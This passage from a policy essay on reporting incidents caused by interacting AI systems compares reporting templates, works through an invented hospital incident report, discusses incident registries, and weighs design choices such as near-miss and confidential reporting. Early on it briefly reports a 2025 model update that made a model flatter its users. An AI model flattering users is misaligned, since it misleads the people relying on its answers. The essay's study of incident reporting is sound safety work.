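The list has no separate place for other agents. An analyst who examines B would probably file A's low rank under poor information, and an analyst who examines A would treat B as part of the surroundings. Both analysts could be correct, but neither would identify the pair as the problem. One of Ezell and colleagues' examples comes close to an interaction, though inside a single company. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made a model flatter its users. OpenAI said the cause may have been a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial.

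In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) list 17 things to record about an incident, based on input from 23 experts. The list includes every message between agents, everything an agent read from or wrote to its memory, and who delegated the task to whom. It also separates the agents that the designers planned for from those that took part, because an agent can decide during a task which others to call. Pustozerova and colleagues recognise that harm can arise from interactions between components that each perform as expected. But their scheme is for security incidents, in which somebody attacks an agent, and only someone with access to all the agents' records can fill it in.

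Sidhu and colleagues offer the most practical reporting form. The reporter fills in a separate entry for each system that may have contributed, giving its name, version, use and any known interaction with other systems. The reporter also marks dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown.

| Information about the incident | Causal framework (2025) | Expert scheme (2026) | Template (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
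| Other systems present | Tools, and other models inside the same agent | All agents, planned and actual | One entry per system |
| Messages between systems | In the agent's own logs | Complete record | Short description |
| Confidence in each cause | No | No | No, only in dates and numbers |
| Others notified | No | No | No |

### A sample report for the hospital

The following report is invented. It is based on the 2026 template and adds a comparison period, a confidence level for each possible cause, and a list of others notified.

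| Field | Entry | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | The hospital, first report, 4 June | Known |
| Systems present | Triage software A, version 4.2; bed software B, version 7.1, installed on 1 May; patient record system, version 3.0, which connects them | Known |
| Messages exchanged | A sent B each patient's rank without marking doubtful ranks as provisional | Known |
| Sequence | A low rank, then a move to the distant ward: 6 of the 12 delayed patients and 40 of the other 988 | Known |
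| Outcome | 12 dangerous delays among 1,000 patients in May, no deaths | Known |
| Comparison | 3 dangerous delays among 1,000 patients in April, with A alone | Known |
| Near misses | About 20 more patients whom nurses found in time | Estimated |
| Cause: A and B together | Likely | Hospital's judgement |
| Cause: no nurses' rounds in the distant ward | Likely | Hospital's judgement |
| Cause: A alone | Unlikely, since April was normal | Hospital's judgement |
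| Cause: B alone | Unknown, since the hospital has never run B without A | Hospital's judgement |
| Others notified | Companies A and B, on 4 June, with the number of the hospital's report | Known |

The sequence is the most informative line in the report. Half of the delayed patients were ranked low and then moved to the distant ward, compared with 4% of the others. The comparison with April is weaker evidence, because a gap this wide would occur by chance about 4% of the time even if the true rate had stayed the same, and May might have been busier. But April gives the authority a second of the four rates it needs for the interaction contrast. Hospitals that use only B, or neither product, would have to supply the other two.

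The hospital did not attach its logs, because they contain patients' details and perhaps clues to how A and B work. Ezell and colleagues sensibly suggest that the report contain redacted extracts and that companies keep the complete logs for investigators who request them. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that if reports include confidential information, an attacker might break into a company that has to report incidents just to make it disclose that information.

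Keeping logs creates privacy risks, so companies delete them. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers could opt out of storage entirely. Thirty days is too short for harms that take months to notice. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving car incidents in a public database. The EU's six-month minimum for logs of high-risk systems would barely cover that average. A reasonable compromise is to delete routine logs on schedule but stop deletion at every company involved as soon as one party reports an incident. Notifying both companies on the first day makes this possible.

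### What existing collections can show

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathers 487 records of publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and similar systems. Its main population is the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. Real harm occurred in 81 of these (24%). Most of the others are demonstrations or reports of weaknesses that nobody is known to have exploited.

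The 24% therefore mainly reflects what people choose to publish. Without the ten largest sources, it rises to 40%. Kumar and colleagues warn against using it as a failure rate. They also declare that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives them a conflict of interest in choosing and labelling records. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check was not independent.

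The registry is still useful for finding cases that tests leave out. In the full collection, 92 records describe failures without any attacker, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a well-known test of agents, begin with an attacker's instruction. Interaction harms can also occur without an attacker, and a test like this would miss those.

Kumar and colleagues label some interactions between agents. One label marks failures in a multi-agent system. Two others, from a list by the software security group OWASP, cover tampering with messages between agents and faults that spread from one agent to others. A failure between two agents that each work as intended would fit only the first label, which also covers failures caused by one broken agent. Kumar and colleagues publish the labels but don't analyse how many harms arose between systems.

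The AI Incident Database is larger, with 1,200 incidents in October 2025, but less specific about agents. It links news stories to incidents and offers several optional sets of categories for harms, causes and risks. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of these sets to the whole database. An editor may well have described an interaction between AI systems in an entry's text, but a search by category can't reliably count such cases.

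### Half a million pairs

Better forms alone would not make dangerous pairs of systems easy to find. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* systems, so 1,000 AI products form 499,500 pairs. Even if each of the 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database had involved a different pair of these products, 99.8% of the pairs would have no report. The same products form about 166 million groups of three.

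Omega, the measure that drug safety analysts use for pairs of medicines, gives no signal until there are at least three reports of the same pair and the same harm, even when the expected number is close to zero. If people report one harm in ten and half of their reports name both systems, the third usable report arrives, on average, after 60 harms. Pairs with plenty of reports carry a risk of false alarms. A test that wrongly flags one harmless pair in a thousand would flag about 500 of the 499,500 pairs.

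Nobody counts how often each pair is in use, either. Suppose 300 hospitals use A with B, and 5 use A with a rival bed program, C. If the first pair appears in 30 reports and the second in 3, the second has six times as many reports per hospital, although the first looks worse by total reports. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incident databases can't measure risk without data on how widely people use the systems and how often they report incidents. Self-driving cars are an exception, because California collects data on the miles that companies drive in tests. No similar figure exists for two AI products in the same hospital.

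Analysts can reduce the number of pairs by grouping products. If the 1,000 products fall into 20 types, such as triage or bed allocation, there are only 210 combinations of types, including two products of the same type. A signal for "triage with bed allocation" could appear years before one for A with B. However, a few dangerous products may make a whole type look dangerous, or go unnoticed among many safe ones. Authorities could also require deployers to list once a year which AI products they run together. This would cost less than requiring more incident reports, and would show which of the half a million possible pairs are in use.

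### Outcome or suspected cause

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine US industries, from aviation to pesticides, and identified seven choices in designing a reporting system: its purpose, who sends and receives reports, the kind of incident, how close an event must come to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens afterwards. Wei and Heim do not treat interactions between systems separately, but several of these choices affect whether anyone would find one.

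A duty to report based on outcomes suits harms from interacting AI systems, because a hospital, for example, can count delays without knowing what caused them. A duty that depends on a suspected cause, like the one in the EU's AI Act, is easier to avoid. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers exploited vague American rules on safety defects by denying that their cars had any, including one that later recalled its cars for the same problems.

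Individual reports are necessary only for deaths and serious injuries. For lesser harms, a monthly summary with the number of patients, the number of delays and the products in use would be shorter and more useful for calculating rates. If every delay required a report on every AI product in use, a hospital with 10 products and 12 delays a month would file 1,440 entries a year. The OECD's wide definition is open to the same objection, that it would produce too many reports.

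Neither kind of duty would reveal a harm like the higher petrol margins in Germany, where no single event stands out.

### Provider or deployer first

Providers are the usual choice to file incident reports because they have engineers and technical records. They also have customers in many places, so they can notice when, for example, five hospitals have the same problem. Manufacturers file about 90% of the reports in the FDA's main database, according to an analysis that Wei and Heim cite.

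The case for relying on the deployer for incident reports is stronger for interaction harms, because only the deployer, here the hospital, sees the whole interaction. People also tend to complain to whoever is nearest. In a European survey, 81% of consumers with a faulty product had told the shop or service provider, 26% had told the manufacturer and 10% had told a public authority.

Deployers may also be poor reporters. A small clinic may have nobody who can read a log, and a hospital may prefer to blame software rather than its own lack of nurses' rounds. It makes sense for the deployer to send a short first report on the outcome and the products present, and for each provider to add technical details within a fixed time. The authority can then compare accounts from parties with different interests.

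### Joint or separate reports

In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren argues that separate reports leave every authority with an incomplete account of an incident. Each provider reports what its own logs contain, and EU law splits the reports between the AI Office and national authorities. Nugteren wants the AI Office to develop coordinated investigations, and wants agents to have identifiers that other systems can verify, so that investigators can establish which agents took part.

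A single joint report would put everything in one place, but the companies would have to agree on its wording. They would probably take longer and leave out whatever they disputed, which is often what an investigator most needs to know.

Competition law is another obstacle to sharing safety information. Wei and Heim list its effect among the legal questions policymakers should clarify. A and B sell different products, so an exchange about delayed patients carries little risk. But two suppliers of pricing software are rivals, and a joint inquiry into why prices rose could involve the private data that American courts worry about. Each could send its data to the authority instead of to the other. For other products, a narrow legal duty to share reports of harm, like the one for makers of a medicine and its injector, would remove most of the doubt about whether sharing is legal.

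Separate reports with a shared number keep most of the advantages of a joint report. In Sidhu and colleagues' proposal, the receiving authority assigns a number to the first report so that the reporter can add to it later. If the hospital passes this number to A and B, their reports can go in the same file. A single place to submit reports would also help. American companies face at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements from 22 federal agencies, some of them duplicates, but for chemical spills and railway accidents, one national centre receives reports and forwards them to the right agency.

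### Near misses

In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. For rare pairs of systems, including near misses could therefore produce several hundred reports instead of one. A near miss, such as a nurse finding a patient in the distant ward in time, can involve the same interaction between systems as a harmful event.

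The argument against including near misses in incident reports is that almost anything can count as one. Compulsory reporting would also be hard to enforce, because nobody outside a hospital, for example, would know what it had left out. Most industries therefore make near-miss reporting voluntary, with mixed results. The US aviation system has received more than two million reports since 1975, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined a system modelled on it.

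Narrowly defined voluntary reports seem the better choice for AI. Staff could report each time they had to correct an action that one system took because of another. Wei and Heim's review suggests that near-miss reports need details of communication between systems to be useful, and the "messages exchanged" line in the sample report would supply those details.

### Outside and confidential reports

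Outsiders discovered several of the harms in earlier cases, including the petrol margins and the agents' activity at RubyGems. Nugteren wants researchers, users and campaign groups to be able to notify authorities of suspected incidents between agents, since some patterns are visible only from outside. The quality of these reports can be poor, because outsiders rarely know the software versions and competitors could file false reports. An authority can treat the reports as reasons to request records from the companies rather than as findings.

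People inside a company know more about its incidents than outsiders do, but they also risk more by reporting them. In a survey of healthcare staff, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Fear of legal consequences may be stronger with interaction harms, because the first company to report links itself to a harm that it may only partly have caused.

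American aviation deals with this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collect the reports and remove the names. With some exceptions, the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that EU aviation rules combine similar protection with a legal duty to report.

Too much protection would be unfair to the delayed patients, who may need evidence to claim compensation. A law could protect the report while keeping the logs and medical records available to the courts. Reporting would then leave neither companies nor patients worse off. Companies might still respond by keeping fewer records, a known problem that Wei and Heim note, so the protection should apply only if companies preserve the logs.

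Removing names is less effective for rare combinations. If only one hospital in a region uses A with B, naming the two products identifies the hospital. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend categories broad enough to contain several reports each, and warn that rare combinations may otherwise identify someone or be left out when the publisher suppresses small numbers. Analysts most need to see these rare combinations. The authority would therefore have to keep the exact products and versions for its own analysis, let approved researchers use them under supervision, and publish only the broader types.
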